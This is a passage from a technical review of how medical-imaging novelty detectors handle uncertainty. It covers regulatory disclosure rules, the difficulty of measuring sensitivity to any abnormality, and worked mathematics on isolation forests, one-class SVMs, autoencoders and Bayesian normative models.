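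The interval also applies only where 20% of patients have the disease, as in the study. If 2% had it, the positive predictive value would be about 9%, for the same reason that hospital A's flags were less reliable than hospital B's. FDA suggests that makers monitor changes in disease prevalence after a tool reaches the market, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless the special controls require one.

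Patient-level uncertainty would have to differ between patients. It might be a calibrated probability of disease for each scan, or a warning that the model's training data included few similar scans. Regulators could check either one only across many scans, so it also needs a large validation study with enough cases at each level of stated uncertainty.

### What makers disclose

Recommendations about confidence intervals help hospitals only if makers publish the results. The FDA keeps a list of authorised AI-enabled devices based on publicly available information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices. Of these summaries, 59 did not give the sample size of the evaluation, and 93 did not report testing at more than one site.

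Without a sample size, a hospital cannot even calculate the interval around the average. The audit covered all types of medical AI and predates the draft guidance, so current radiology summaries may be better. It also measured only what manufacturers published, and they may have given the FDA more.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and international principles

The European Union regulates tools that flag abnormal scans under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation covers safety and clinical evidence, and requires makers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of each device's accuracy. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software. Makers can combine the documentation for both laws.

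Three articles of the AI Act bear on uncertainty:

- Article 13 requires instructions that help users interpret the output. They must state the expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, and to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation".
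- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and makers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

None of these articles mentions uncertainty for an individual case. Article 14 comes closest, because a radiologist who has to decide when to override a tool needs some sign of when it is unreliable. A maker could argue that training, written limitations and the image itself are enough. The text seems to permit either reading, so harmonised standards or court decisions may have to settle the question.

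The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest, so makers need to check the amended text for the binding date.

The United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medical devices, issued voluntary transparency principles with FDA and Health Canada in 2024. They encourage makers to give users clear information about a device's performance and limitations. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its own principles of good machine learning practice, building on an earlier set from the same three regulators. FDA cites the earlier set for the idea that studies should measure the "Human-AI team" and not only the model. None of these principles creates a legal duty to report uncertainty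 for each scan.

Regulators have recently turned their attention to generative AI. In August, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes a Boston conference where American and British officials discussed rules for the technology.

### Why "any abnormality" is hard to prove

Most of these texts are written for tools that look for something specific. The maker of a tool that detects brain haemorrhage can collect scans with and without haemorrhage and report the tool's sensitivity. A novelty detector is meant to flag any kind of abnormality, so its overall sensitivity depends on which abnormalities the maker includes in the test set.

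Suppose a detector flags 95% of large haemorrhages, 70% of tumours and 30% of small early strokes, and two laboratories each test it on 1,000 abnormal scans.

| Abnormality | Share flagged | Scans at laboratory 1 | Scans at laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large haemorrhage | 95% | 600 | 200 |
| Tumour | 70% | 200 | 200 |
| Small early stroke | 30% | 200 | 600 |
| Overall sensitivity | | 77% | 51% |
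| 95% confidence interval | | about 74% to 80% | about 48% to 54% |

The detector is identical, and both laboratories calculated correctly. Their intervals don't overlap because a confidence interval accounts for the number of scans, not for the choice of diseases. In general, if w_k is the share of abnormal scans with disease k and s_k is the detector's sensitivity to that disease, then

overall sensitivity = Σ w_k × s_k

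A maker therefore has to justify the weights as well as measure the sensitivities. It could use consecutive scans from several hospitals so that the mix of diseases matches routine practice. Common diseases would then dominate the result, but one reason to buy a novelty detector is to catch rare ones.

Sensitivity estimates for rare diseases also have wide confidence intervals. If the test set contains five scans of a rare disease and the detector flags all five, the 95% interval for its sensitivity to that disease runs from about 48% to 100%. If it flags 20 out of 20, the lower limit is about 83%. If the test set contains no scans of a disease, the maker has no direct evidence of the detector's sensitivity to it.

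"Abnormal" is also hard to define. A harmless cyst, an old healed stroke and the normal shrinkage of an ageing brain all differ from a young healthy brain, but only some of them need a doctor's attention. The maker must decide in advance which findings count, and experts applying that definition may still disagree about particular scans. If the maker changes the definition after seeing the results, it can relabel false alarms as correct detections. The FDA's advice to fix the study protocol and analysis plan before validation is therefore especially useful for novelty detectors.

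A more defensible submission would make narrower claims. The maker could report the detector's sensitivity separately for each disease with enough test scans, and its false-flag rate in healthy people by age and scanner. The labelling could say that the detector may flag other abnormalities, but that its sensitivity to them is unknown. This fits FDA's advice to disclose limitations such as a training set with few examples of a rare presentation. The false-flag rate is easier to measure than sensitivity because normal scans are plentiful, and some statistical methods can guarantee a limit on it under certain assumptions.

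Such a submission would make the product harder to sell, because its main attraction is that it can find diseases nobody listed. But no finite test set can support a claim of a single sensitivity to "any abnormality".

### Should regulators require uncertainty for each patient?

The argument for requiring tools to report uncertainty for each scan is that a hospital can use a confidence interval for average performance to choose between products, but a radiologist can't use it to decide which flags to doubt. Wrong advice also makes readers less accurate, as the mammography experiments found, and makers have little commercial reason to advertise that their tool's results are uncertain. A common rule would keep a candid maker from losing sales to a competitor whose product always appears certain.

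The most serious objection to requiring a percentage is that regulators have no agreed way to determine what it should be. Two reasonable methods can give different uncertainties for the same scan, and both can look well calibrated on average. Calibrating a novelty detector to give a probability of disease also requires abnormal scans and the local prevalence, which the maker may not have. If the law required a percentage, many makers would probably supply one that was accurate only in the hospital where they tested the tool.

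More information can also make decisions worse. Rezaeian and colleagues found that high confidence scores led clinicians to rely too much on a system, and the FDA warns against information overload. A requirement could encourage makers to label many difficult scans "uncertain", which would protect their accuracy figures and leave radiologists with more work.

These objections are strong against a mandatory percentage but weaker against a duty to disclose. Regulators could require every maker to say whether its tool estimates uncertainty for individual scans. Makers that display such an estimate would have to show that, at hospitals that did not supply the training data, errors are more common when the estimated uncertainty is high. They would also have to report how often the tool gives no result. A maker could meet these requirements with either a Bayesian or a non-Bayesian method.

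## Mathematical analysis: scores from isolation forests, one-class SVMs and autoencoders

Standard isolation forests, one-class support vector machines (SVMs) and autoencoders score how unusual a scan is, but they don't estimate uncertainty for individual scans. An isolation forest's score reflects how few random cuts it takes to separate the scan from the training scans. A one-class SVM's score reflects where the scan lies relative to a boundary around the training scans. An autoencoder's score is the error a neural network makes when it reconstructs the scan.

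### Isolation forests

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. Their idea was that random cuts through a dataset will separate an unusual point from the rest sooner than an ordinary one. The method needs a list of numbers, called features, for each scan, such as the volumes of several brain structures. The algorithm builds a tree in four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the training scans, often 256.
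2. Pick a feature at random, and a random cut between its lowest and highest values in the subset.
3. Send the scans below the cut down one branch and the others down the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each branch until every scan is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

A forest often has 100 such trees. A new scan x passes down each of them, and its depth h(x) is the number of cuts it meets before its branch ends. The score is

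s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

where E[h(x)] is the scan's mean depth over the trees and n is the number of training scans per tree. The term c(n) is the average depth to expect in a tree of that size, 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n, with H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. A scan of exactly average depth scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the depth approaches zero.

With 256 scans per tree, c is about 10.24, so a scan with a mean depth of 5 scores 2^(−5/10.24), or 0.71. This is not a 71% chance of anything. It means that the scan needed about half as many cuts as average. The formula contains nothing about disease, and the power of 2 is only a convention. If a maker squared every score and the threshold, 0.71 would become 0.50 and the tool would flag exactly the same scans. In fact, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, leave out the power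 and analyse the mean depth directly, since it ranks the scans identically. (Zhou is a co-author of this paper too.)

### What the spread between trees measures

The trees' cuts are random, so a scan's depth varies from tree to tree, and it is easy to calculate an interval from this variation. If a scan's depths over 100 trees have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval for the mean depth is about 4.6 to 5.4, and the interval for the score is about 0.69 to 0.73. With 10,000 trees, the score interval would shrink to between 0.711 and 0.715.

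Growing more trees in an isolation forest gives the tool's maker no more information about patients. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a fixed training set, the mean depth converges to a single value as the number of trees grows. In their experiments with 100 to 1,000 trees, the error fell rapidly. But a different group of healthy volunteers would have given a different value. The interval doesn't cover that difference, so it doesn't fully measure the score's uncertainty.

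They also derive the value exactly for the case of one feature. If the training values in ascending order are x₁ to xₙ, the expected depth of training value xᵢ is

Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) for j from 2 to i, plus Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ) for j from i+1 to n

Suppose the feature is the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, and the training set is five healthy people. Four have volumes of 20, 22, 24 and 26 ml. The fifth has either 40 ml or 27 ml, depending on who volunteered. With unlimited trees, new scans would get these scores:

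| New scan | Score if the fifth volunteer has 40 ml | Score if the fifth volunteer has 27 ml |
|---|---|---|
| 24 ml | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 40 ml | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 100 ml | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Every cut lies between the lowest and highest training values, so a scan beyond that range follows the same branches as the most extreme training scan, and the score stops rising. A patient with 100 ml therefore gets the same score as one with 40 ml. Zheng and colleagues show with a four-point example that the exact formula doesn't extend to several features. The plateau still occurs with several features, because moving one feature further past its highest training value never sends the scan down a different branch.

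The difference between the two columns is stranger, because the score falls when the scan becomes less familiar. A new scan of 40 ml scores 0.70 when the training set includes a healthy person's scan of the same volume, but only 0.53, which is close to average, without it. An interval based on the trees would have almost no width in either case, so either score would look very precise to a user.

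*Anomaly Detection Forest*, by Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam, describes both effects as weaknesses of forests that learn from normal examples only. Healthy people with rare values get high scores, and an abnormal scan is likely to get a high score only if some training scan is extreme in the same way. Sternby and colleagues dispute the earlier report by Liu and his co-authors that the method works equally well without anomalies in the training data. Their own forest, which places some cuts outside the training range, outperformed the original on a set of 14 public datasets.

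An isolation forest can also score an abnormal scan as normal when no single feature is extreme. In *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario*, Ulrich, Krňávek and colleagues (2025) build a tree from 12 points in two clusters, one at the upper left of a graph and one at the lower right. They then add a new point at the lower left, 65 units from its nearest neighbour. The first cut is horizontal and groups the new point with the lower-right cluster. The later cuts were made to divide that cluster, and the new point ends up at depth 5. One training point has a depth of only 2, so the tree scores the new point as more normal than that training point. Other trees in a forest would cut differently, but none would have a cut designed to isolate a point that was absent during training.

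Isolation forests can also miss anomalies in the middle of the range. Suppose half the training scans come from a scanner that produces dark images and half from one that produces bright images. A scan of intermediate brightness resembles neither group. Zheng and colleagues prove, again for one feature, that the forest ranks such a point as the most anomalous only if the gap on each side of it exceeds a minimum that grows roughly with the square root of the number of normal points. For a point at the edge of the range, the minimum gap does not grow this way. If the training data accidentally includes several similar abnormal scans, the gap needed to detect them all grows with the square of their number.

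### One-class SVMs

A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal scans. It starts with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scans are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Identical scans have a similarity of 1, which falls towards 0 as the distance between their features increases. The developer sets σ, which determines how quickly it falls. The detector then calculates

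f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ

The sum is a weighted average of the new scan's similarity to the training scans. The weights αᵢ are zero or positive and, in the standard scaling, add up to 1. Training sets many of them to zero, so the boundary depends on only some of the training scans. The offset ρ is the minimum average similarity a scan needs to count as normal. f(x) is positive inside the boundary and negative outside it, so a detector that gives higher scores to stranger scans has to use −f(x).

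To find the weights and ρ, training solves the following problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here φ(xᵢ) is the position of training scan i in the space that the kernel defines, w is the direction in which the detector separates the scans from the origin of that space, and ξᵢ is how far scan i falls short of the boundary. The developer chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1, which limits how many training scans can fall outside the boundary. Each training scan has a weight of at most 1/(νn), and every scan outside the boundary gets this maximum weight. Since the weights add up to 1, at most νn scans can be outside. With n = 1,000 training scans and ν = 0.05, that is at most 50.

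In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) introduced ν as the intended probability that a new example from the same source falls outside the boundary. If the training scans are all healthy, ν is therefore a target for the false-flag rate, not an estimate of how common disease is. The limit of 50 is guaranteed for the training scans, but more than 5% of new healthy scans may be flagged, especially if the training set was small or the new scans come from another scanner.

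The Gaussian kernel also gives distant scans nearly identical scores. Suppose ρ is 0.4. If a scan's nearest training scan is 3σ away, every similarity in the sum is at most 0.011, so its score lies between −0.400 and −0.389. At both 5σ and 50σ, the score is −0.400 to three decimal places, so a scan of a brain with a moderately unusual shape could score the same as a misfiled knee scan.

This does less harm than the plateau in an isolation forest's scores. A very distant scan gets an SVM score near −ρ, the lowest possible, so it is always flagged as abnormal, whereas a forest can give it an unremarkable 0.53. The SVM score only fails to show how abnormal the scan is, so a hospital that wanted to treat misfiled scans differently from suspected disease couldn't use it to separate them.

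### One-class SVMs on epilepsy scans

*Detection of Lesions Underlying Intractable Epilepsy on T1-Weighted MRI* (El Azami, Hammers and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to small brain malformations that cause seizures and that radiologists often miss. The team trained a separate one-class SVM for each of 1.5 million voxels, using scans of 77 healthy people. Each SVM used only two features, one for grey matter extending into white matter and one for a blurred junction between the two.

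The healthy scans came from one scanner but two slightly different protocols, one used for 37 people and the other for 40. The researchers trained a set of SVMs for each group, setting ν to 0.03 for the group of 37 and 0.05 for the group of 40. This meant that at any one voxel, at most one person in the first group and two in the second could fall outside the boundary.

To set the threshold, they left out one healthy person at a time, trained on the others and scored the person left out. This gave them a distribution of scores for healthy voxels. They put the threshold where only one healthy voxel in a thousand would be more extreme (p = 0.001), rather than at the boundary itself. It fell at −0.95 for one protocol and −1.07 for the other. A voxel scoring −1.00 would therefore be suspicious under the first protocol but not under the second, so a raw score has no fixed meaning. The two groups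 also differed in their members and in the SVM settings, so the protocol may not account for the whole gap.

The tool then grouped suspicious voxels into clusters and discarded the small ones. In 11 patients with 13 lesions, it found 10 of the lesions, with an average of 3.2 false clusters per patient. Experts who looked at the same type of scan had found 5. A standard statistical comparison with the healthy group found 7 at best, with 6.3 false clusters per patient. These are good results for a detector trained without any lesions, though the study was small and microscopic examination after surgery had confirmed only five of the lesions.

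In El Azami and colleagues' output, p = 0.001 is the chance that a healthy voxel would score so low, not the probability that a cluster is abnormal, as they describe it. About 1,500 of the 1.5 million voxels in a healthy brain should score that low. The tool marked 45 clusters in the 11 patients, and if each lesion found corresponds to one cluster, 10 of them (about 22%) were correct. Even in this study, where every patient had a lesion, a radiologist who took p = 0.001 to mean 99.9% certainty would be badly misled.

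The results also depended heavily on the threshold. The tool had missed two patients' lesions because the clusters were too small. At p = 0.005 it found both, but false clusters rose from 3 to 13 in one patient and from 1 to 15 in the other.

A one-class SVM can detect abnormalities only in the features that its developer gives it. El Azami and colleagues picked their two features because earlier work had linked them to these malformations. A tumour that changed neither feature would get a normal score.

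### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network in two parts. The encoder compresses a scan x into a short list of numbers, z = e(x), and the decoder tries to rebuild the scan from that list, x̂ = d(z). During training, the network adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt normal scans as close as possible to the originals. A common score is the mean squared difference over the N pixels:

s(x) = (1/N) Σ (xₖ − x̂ₖ)²

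According to Salehi and colleagues, the method assumes that the network rebuilds new normal scans as accurately as those it trained on, and abnormal scans less accurately. They point to recent work in which these assumptions did not always hold.

Training does not force the network to redraw disease badly. It learns to draw edges, smooth regions and bright or dark patches, which also make up many lesions. With a long enough code, the network could copy every scan exactly, which would reduce both its training error and the score of every tumour to zero. A shorter code prevents this but also loses healthy detail that varies between people, such as small vessels and the exact folds of the brain. A developer with only normal scans can measure this loss but not how well the network copies lesions.

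Deep SVDD, a related detector, can fail in the opposite way. It trains a neural network to place normal scans close to a central point and scores new scans by their distance from it. Salehi and colleagues note that after long training the network can map every input, normal or not, to the same point. Here too, the detector is useless even though its training objective appears perfectly satisfied.

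Even if the network replaces a lesion with healthy tissue, the score depends on how much the lesion stands out. Suppose a lesion covers m of the N pixels, differs from the surrounding tissue by a contrast c, and the network copies a share r of that contrast. The lesion then adds about

(m/N) × (1 − r)² × c²

to the score. Take an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a network whose typical error on healthy tissue is 0.03 per pixel. A lesion of 100 pixels would have these effects:

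| Scan | Score |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.0009 |
| Faint lesion (contrast 0.05), not copied | 0.0009 |
| Bright lesion (contrast 0.5), not copied | 0.0034 |
| Bright lesion, half its contrast copied | 0.0015 |
| Healthy but noisier, with a typical error of 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The faint lesion adds less than 3% to the score, a negligible amount. The bright lesion adds a hundred times as much because the formula squares the contrast. If the network reproduces half of that contrast, the lesion's contribution falls by three quarters, and the patient scores lower than a healthy person with a noisy scan.

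Contrast is a poor measure of medical importance. Fresh blood and an early stroke are both emergencies, but the blood is bright on CT while the stroke may hardly change the density of the tissue. A harmless metal implant can produce a larger reconstruction error than either. A map of the errors avoids averaging a small lesion over the whole image, but it has the same bias towards contrast.

### What the three scores leave out

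Salehi and colleagues formally describe the task as estimating the probability that an input is normal. None of the three formulas calculates this probability, and Bayes' rule shows that it cannot be calculated from normal training scans alone.

The scores also don't show whether a detector had too little training data. The term c(n) adjusts an isolation forest's score for the number of scans per tree, so a forest trained on five people and one trained on thousands produce scores on the same scale. One-class SVMs and autoencoders also give scores in the same format whether they were trained on 37 people or 37,000.

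If the training data differ from the hospital's own scans, for example because they came from another scanner, the scores may shift in either direction. Extra noise raises an autoencoder's error, and unfamiliar feature values push an SVM's score towards its minimum of −ρ. An isolation forest may give the same scans higher or lower scores, depending on which branches they fall into. In each case the radiologist would see an ordinary score with no warning that it is unreliable. Only tests on other scanners can show how much the false-flag rate changes.

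A guessed contamination factor gives the threshold no better basis. Suppose a developer trains a detector on 1,000 healthy scans. A contamination factor of 1% sets the threshold to flag 10 of them, 5% flags 50 and 10% flags 100, although none are abnormal. The developer is therefore choosing the false-flag rate on these scans, even though the factor appears to estimate the frequency of disease.

Applying the contamination factor to a hospital's own unlabelled scans doesn't solve the problem. In hospital A, where 20 of every 1,000 scans are abnormal, a factor of 2% would flag the 20 scans with the highest scores. Those would be the 20 abnormal scans only if the detector scored every abnormal scan above every normal one. In hospital B, where 200 of every 1,000 scans are abnormal, the same setting would still flag only 20, so it would miss at least 180 abnormal scans.

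### What they do well

If a hospital only wants to reorder its reading queue, it can use scores that aren't probabilities, as long as they usually rank abnormal scans above normal ones. Scores from these detectors often do. In a test with simulated malformations, El Azami and colleagues' SVMs reached a voxel-level AUC of 0.95 for blurred junctions and 0.90 for misplaced grey matter, compared with 0.62 for the best standard method on misplaced grey matter.

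For the blurred junctions, one of the standard comparisons had the same AUC as the SVMs. But when both methods falsely marked 1% of healthy voxels, the SVMs found 73% of the lesion voxels and the standard comparison found 23%. Despite the equal AUC, the SVMs were much better in the range where a clinical tool would have to operate.

None of the three methods needs labelled scans of disease for training, and all can be fast. An isolation forest builds each tree from a small subset of the data and scores a scan with only a series of comparisons. An autoencoder needs one pass through the network to score a scan. El Azami and colleagues' design needed more computation because it used 1.5 million SVMs, but running the work in parallel cut the training time from about 28 hours to less than 20 minutes.

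Isolation forests also need little tuning. Zheng and colleagues compared them with a detector that scores each point by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. If k is too small, that detector can score a cluster of anomalies as normal, and if k is too large, it can miss a single anomaly at the edge of the data. The isolation forest has no equivalent setting, which helps developers who have no abnormal scans for tuning.

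## Mathematical analysis: how Bayesian detectors compute uncertainty

Unlike the three scores in the previous section, a Bayesian detector's output can show that the detector had too little training data. Each plausible set of parameter values gives the scan a score, and the spread of these scores measures the epistemic uncertainty.

For neural networks, developers can only approximate this calculation. Gaussian processes are simpler models with an exact solution, so it is easier to see how uncertainty changes a flag.

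### Growth charts for the brain

A normative model works like a growth chart for a scan measurement. It predicts the range of that measurement in healthy people from facts such as age and sex, then scores a patient by how far their measurement is from the prediction. In *Understanding Heterogeneity in Clinical Cohorts Using Normative Models*, Marquand, Rezek and colleagues (2016) used Gaussian processes and data from 491 healthy adults to predict brain activity during a gambling task from a measure of impulsivity. Later teams used the same method for anatomy. In *Nomograms of human hippocampal volume shifted by polygenic scores*, Janahi, Aksman and colleagues (2022) charted the volume of the hippocampus, a memory structure that shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, in 35,686 healthy people aged 45 to 82.

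A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, here curves that relate age to volume. The prior covers every reasonably smooth curve, and a kernel sets how closely the volumes at two ages should be related. Training gives more weight to the curves that pass near the data. At the patient's age, the height of the curve then has a normal distribution with

predicted value = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

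model variance = k** − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

K contains the kernel value for each pair of training people, and k* the values between the patient and each of them. The prior variance at the patient's age is k**, and y lists the training volumes, measured from their average. The noise variance σ² describes how much healthy people of the same age differ from each other. The second equation starts from the prior variance and subtracts what the data have taught the model. The patient's score is

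z = (observed − predicted) / √(noise variance + model variance)

A common rule flags any z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, which should flag 5% of healthy people, half of them for low scores.

Take a patient whose hippocampus measures 2.9 mL when the model predicts 3.5 mL. (Janahi and colleagues' middle values averaged 3.9 mL for women and 4.2 mL for men and fell with age, so 3.5 mL is plausible for an old patient.) The noise SD is 0.25 mL and the prior SD, written s, is 0.30 mL. If n training people share the patient's age and all the others are too far away in age to matter, the second equation reduces to

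model variance = s²σ² / (ns² + σ²)

| Training people of the patient's age | Model SD | z | Flagged at 1.96? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 mL | −1.54 | No |
| 1 | 0.19 mL | −1.90 | No |
| 5 | 0.10 mL | −2.21 | Yes |
| 25 | 0.05 mL | −2.35 | Yes |

The patient, the measurement and the prediction are the same in every row. Only the number of similar people in the training set differs.

A brain scan yields one such z-score per region, often thousands, so a tool still has to combine them into one verdict. Marquand and colleagues averaged the most extreme 1% of each person's z-scores, after trimming, and compared the result with an extreme value distribution, which engineers also use to model floods. Even in their healthy sample, 22 people had regions that deviated significantly, and no region did so in more than three people.

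### Caution or a missed patient?

Marquand and colleagues present the lower confidence where data are sparse as an advantage. *Individualized Gaussian process-based prediction and detection* describes the same behaviour in a study of older people, where uncertainty rose for very old people and very large brains when the training sample was small. This is reasonable because, if the model's estimate of the healthy average at some age is very uncertain, a low volume may only mean that the prediction was wrong. When the calculation includes that possibility, about 6% of healthy people would measure as low as the patient in the first row, compared with 1% in the last row.

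The tool is less sensitive for patients unlike those in its training set. With 25 similar people in the training set, it flags any hippocampal volume below about 3.00 mL. With none, the limit drops to 2.73 mL. Suppose a disease shrinks the hippocampus by 0.6 mL on average and the prediction happens to be right. The tool would flag about 66% of these patients in the first case and 25% in the second. The missed patients would mostly come from groups underrepresented in the training data, such as the very old, who are also the most likely to have dementia.

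The z-score alone also doesn't show why a scan wasn't flagged. A patient from the well-covered age group with a volume of 3.11 mL has a z of about −1.5, the same as the patient with 2.9 mL. The first patient's hippocampus is slightly small, and the model's uncertainty is fairly low. The patient with 2.9 mL may have a very small hippocampus, but the model's uncertainty is too high to establish this.

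In *Unsupervised and Contextual Anomaly Detection with Application to Cardiology*, Bindini (2025) has a better way to report this, using a "normalcy score" that treats z itself as uncertain and gives it an interval. He applied it to aortic diameter, with 1,947 healthy people as the reference, and calls a patient whose interval crosses the threshold a "straddle" case. For the hippocampus, z relative to the noise alone is −2.4 in both situations, but its 95% interval runs from −2.8 to −2.0 with 25 similar people and from −4.8 to about 0 with none. With no similar people, the patient has a 64% probability of falling below the limit for the lowest 2.5% of healthy people. A tool that only checks whether −1.54 is below −1.96 would not flag this patient, but with a straddle label, the radiologist would know that the reference data are too sparse to decide.

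So the smaller z is a sensible way to limit false flags, but a poor way to inform a radiologist. Whether it causes the detector to miss patients in practice depends on how models behave with small training sets. Elleaume, Vieira and colleagues (2026) tested this on 167 people with Alzheimer's disease in *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*. When trained on all 692 available healthy people, their model found an abnormally small left hippocampus in 51 of the patients (30.5%). In an example run with 25 healthy people, it found one in 14 patients (8.4%).

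This was a single run, and the model was a Bayesian linear regression rather than a Gaussian process. A poor fit may also explain part of the drop. For the left amygdala, the share flagged went from 0% with 25 training people to 41.3% with 50 in another example run, and was 28.1% with the full training set, so small samples made the flags erratic as well as rare. The ranking held up better than the number of patients past the threshold, since a classifier that used the z-scores to separate patients from healthy people did about as well with 15 training people as with the full set (AUC 0.86).

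The model's estimated uncertainty was not always large enough when training data were scarce. When Elleaume and colleagues trained the model mostly on younger people, it flagged too many older people, both healthy and ill. It had overestimated the healthy average for older people, and its estimated uncertainty was too small to cover the error.

### Differences between people and gaps in the data

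Marquand and colleagues also write that the model becomes less confident where healthy people vary more. Xu, Kuplicki and colleagues show in *The pitfalls of using Gaussian Process Regression for normative modeling* (2021) that this is wrong for the standard method. The equation for the model variance contains the ages of the people in the training data but not their measurements, y. If the kernel and noise settings are the same, two datasets with the same ages therefore get the same model variance, even if the measurements vary far more in one than in the other.

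The noise term reflects differences between people, but the standard model uses one value for all ages. Xu and colleagues simulated 1,000 points whose true variance ranged from about 0.8 to 7.4, and the fitted noise variance was 3.64 for all of them. In another dataset, where the true variance was constant, the z-scores were sound.

In the hippocampus example, suppose the true SD among healthy people is 0.20 mL at age 50 and 0.35 mL at age 80, but the model uses 0.25 mL for both. An 80-year-old whose hippocampus is 0.6 mL smaller than predicted gets a z of −2.4 and is flagged, although the correct z is about −1.7. A 50-year-old whose hippocampus is 0.45 mL smaller than predicted gets −1.8 and is not flagged, although the correct z is −2.25. More training data would not fix either error, because the model variance is already close to zero.

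Newer models let the noise change with age. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for Multi-Site Normative Modeling of Neuroimaging Data* (2020) models both the average and the spread as functions of the covariates, as does Bindini's Gaussian process. Developers can test the result by counting how many healthy people fall within the predicted interval. According to *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026), a 90% interval for 72-year-old women should contain about 90% of healthy 72-year-old women. A model can meet this target across all ages combined but still miss it for 72-year-olds.

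A Gaussian process's uncertainty also doesn't rise when a scan differs from the training data in a variable the model doesn't use. Suppose a new scanner makes every hippocampus look 0.3 mL smaller. A patient whose age is well represented in the training data still gets a model SD of 0.05 mL, but the tool now flags about 21% of healthy people as having a small hippocampus instead of about 2%. In *Normative Modelling in Neuroimaging*, Alyas, Horsley and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend calibrating a model with scans of healthy people from the new site, but they warn that very small groups can make the scores unreliable.

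Genes are another such variable. Janahi and colleagues found that the charts for people with genes for a large hippocampus and people with genes for a small one differed by about 0.1 mL, equivalent to three years of ageing at 65. In a chart without genetic data, that difference becomes noise.

### Bayesian autoencoders

A Gaussian process normative model needs a measurement such as a volume. An autoencoder works on the image itself, and the previous section's version has a single set of weights θ, the numbers that determine how it compresses and rebuilds a scan. A Bayesian autoencoder has a posterior over those weights:

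p(θ | X) = p(X | θ) p(θ) / p(X)

X is the set of healthy training scans, p(θ) is the prior, and the likelihood p(X | θ) is high when the network rebuilds the training scans well. The denominator requires a sum over every possible setting of perhaps millions of weights, which no computer can carry out. Developers use three main approximations:

- **Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Developers usually turn it off afterwards, but here they leave it on and pass each scan through the network many times, with different parts switched off each time.
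- **Variational inference.** The developer replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate normal distribution for every weight. Training then adjusts the averages and spreads to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. Dropout can be seen as a special case.
- **Ensembles.** The developer trains several autoencoders from different random starting points and treats them as draws from the posterior. Ten networks need about ten times the computation, but they can run in parallel.

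Each method produces a set of networks that all reconstruct healthy scans well. If these networks reconstruct a new scan differently from one another, the training data did not determine how to reconstruct it.

A variational autoencoder's encoder turns a scan into a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, but the network's weights are fixed. Vasilev, Golkov and colleagues used one to find multiple sclerosis lesions in MRI scans in *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders*. For several versions of their score, they drew multiple codes for the same input, rebuilt the input from each and averaged the errors. The spread of those errors reflects the range of codes that could describe the input under this one network, but not how much the result would change if the network were trained on other healthy volunteers.

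Researchers first used Bayesian autoencoders to produce anomaly scores. Pawlowski and colleagues (2018) looked for lesions in brain CT, and Baur and colleagues (2020) used Monte Carlo dropout on brain MRI. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) used a Bayesian variational autoencoder, in which both the weights and the codes are random.

Reinhold, He and colleagues (2020), in *Finding novelty with uncertainty*, show how a network can estimate both kinds of uncertainty for every voxel. They trained a network on 45 healthy people to predict an MRI scan from a CT scan. It has two outputs per voxel, the predicted brightness ŷ and a noise variance σ̂², and training minimises the average of

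(y − ŷ)² / 2σ̂² + ½ log σ̂²

Predicting a high noise variance reduces the penalty for an error in the first term but increases the second term. The best value is the network's average squared error at such voxels. The team then ran each scan through the network 50 times with dropout. The average of σ̂² is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance of ŷ between runs is the epistemic part. They divided the epistemic part by the aleatoric part so that a region that is always hard to predict would not look abnormal. Their evidence is thin because they tested the method only on 25 artificial black cubes in healthy scans and on one patient with real disease.

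### From reconstruction error to a verdict with uncertainty

Yong and Brintrup wanted the uncertainty of the verdict rather than another anomaly score. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw M autoencoders from the approximate posterior. They used 100 for dropout and variational inference and 10 for ensembles.
2. With each autoencoder, calculate the reconstruction error of the new scan and of every training scan.
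3. Convert the new scan's error into an "anomaly probability" pₘ, the share of training scans with an error no higher or the equivalent value from a fitted cumulative distribution.
4. Average the M probabilities to get p, and flag the scan if p reaches a threshold of 0.5 or more.
5. Calculate the uncertainty of the verdict.

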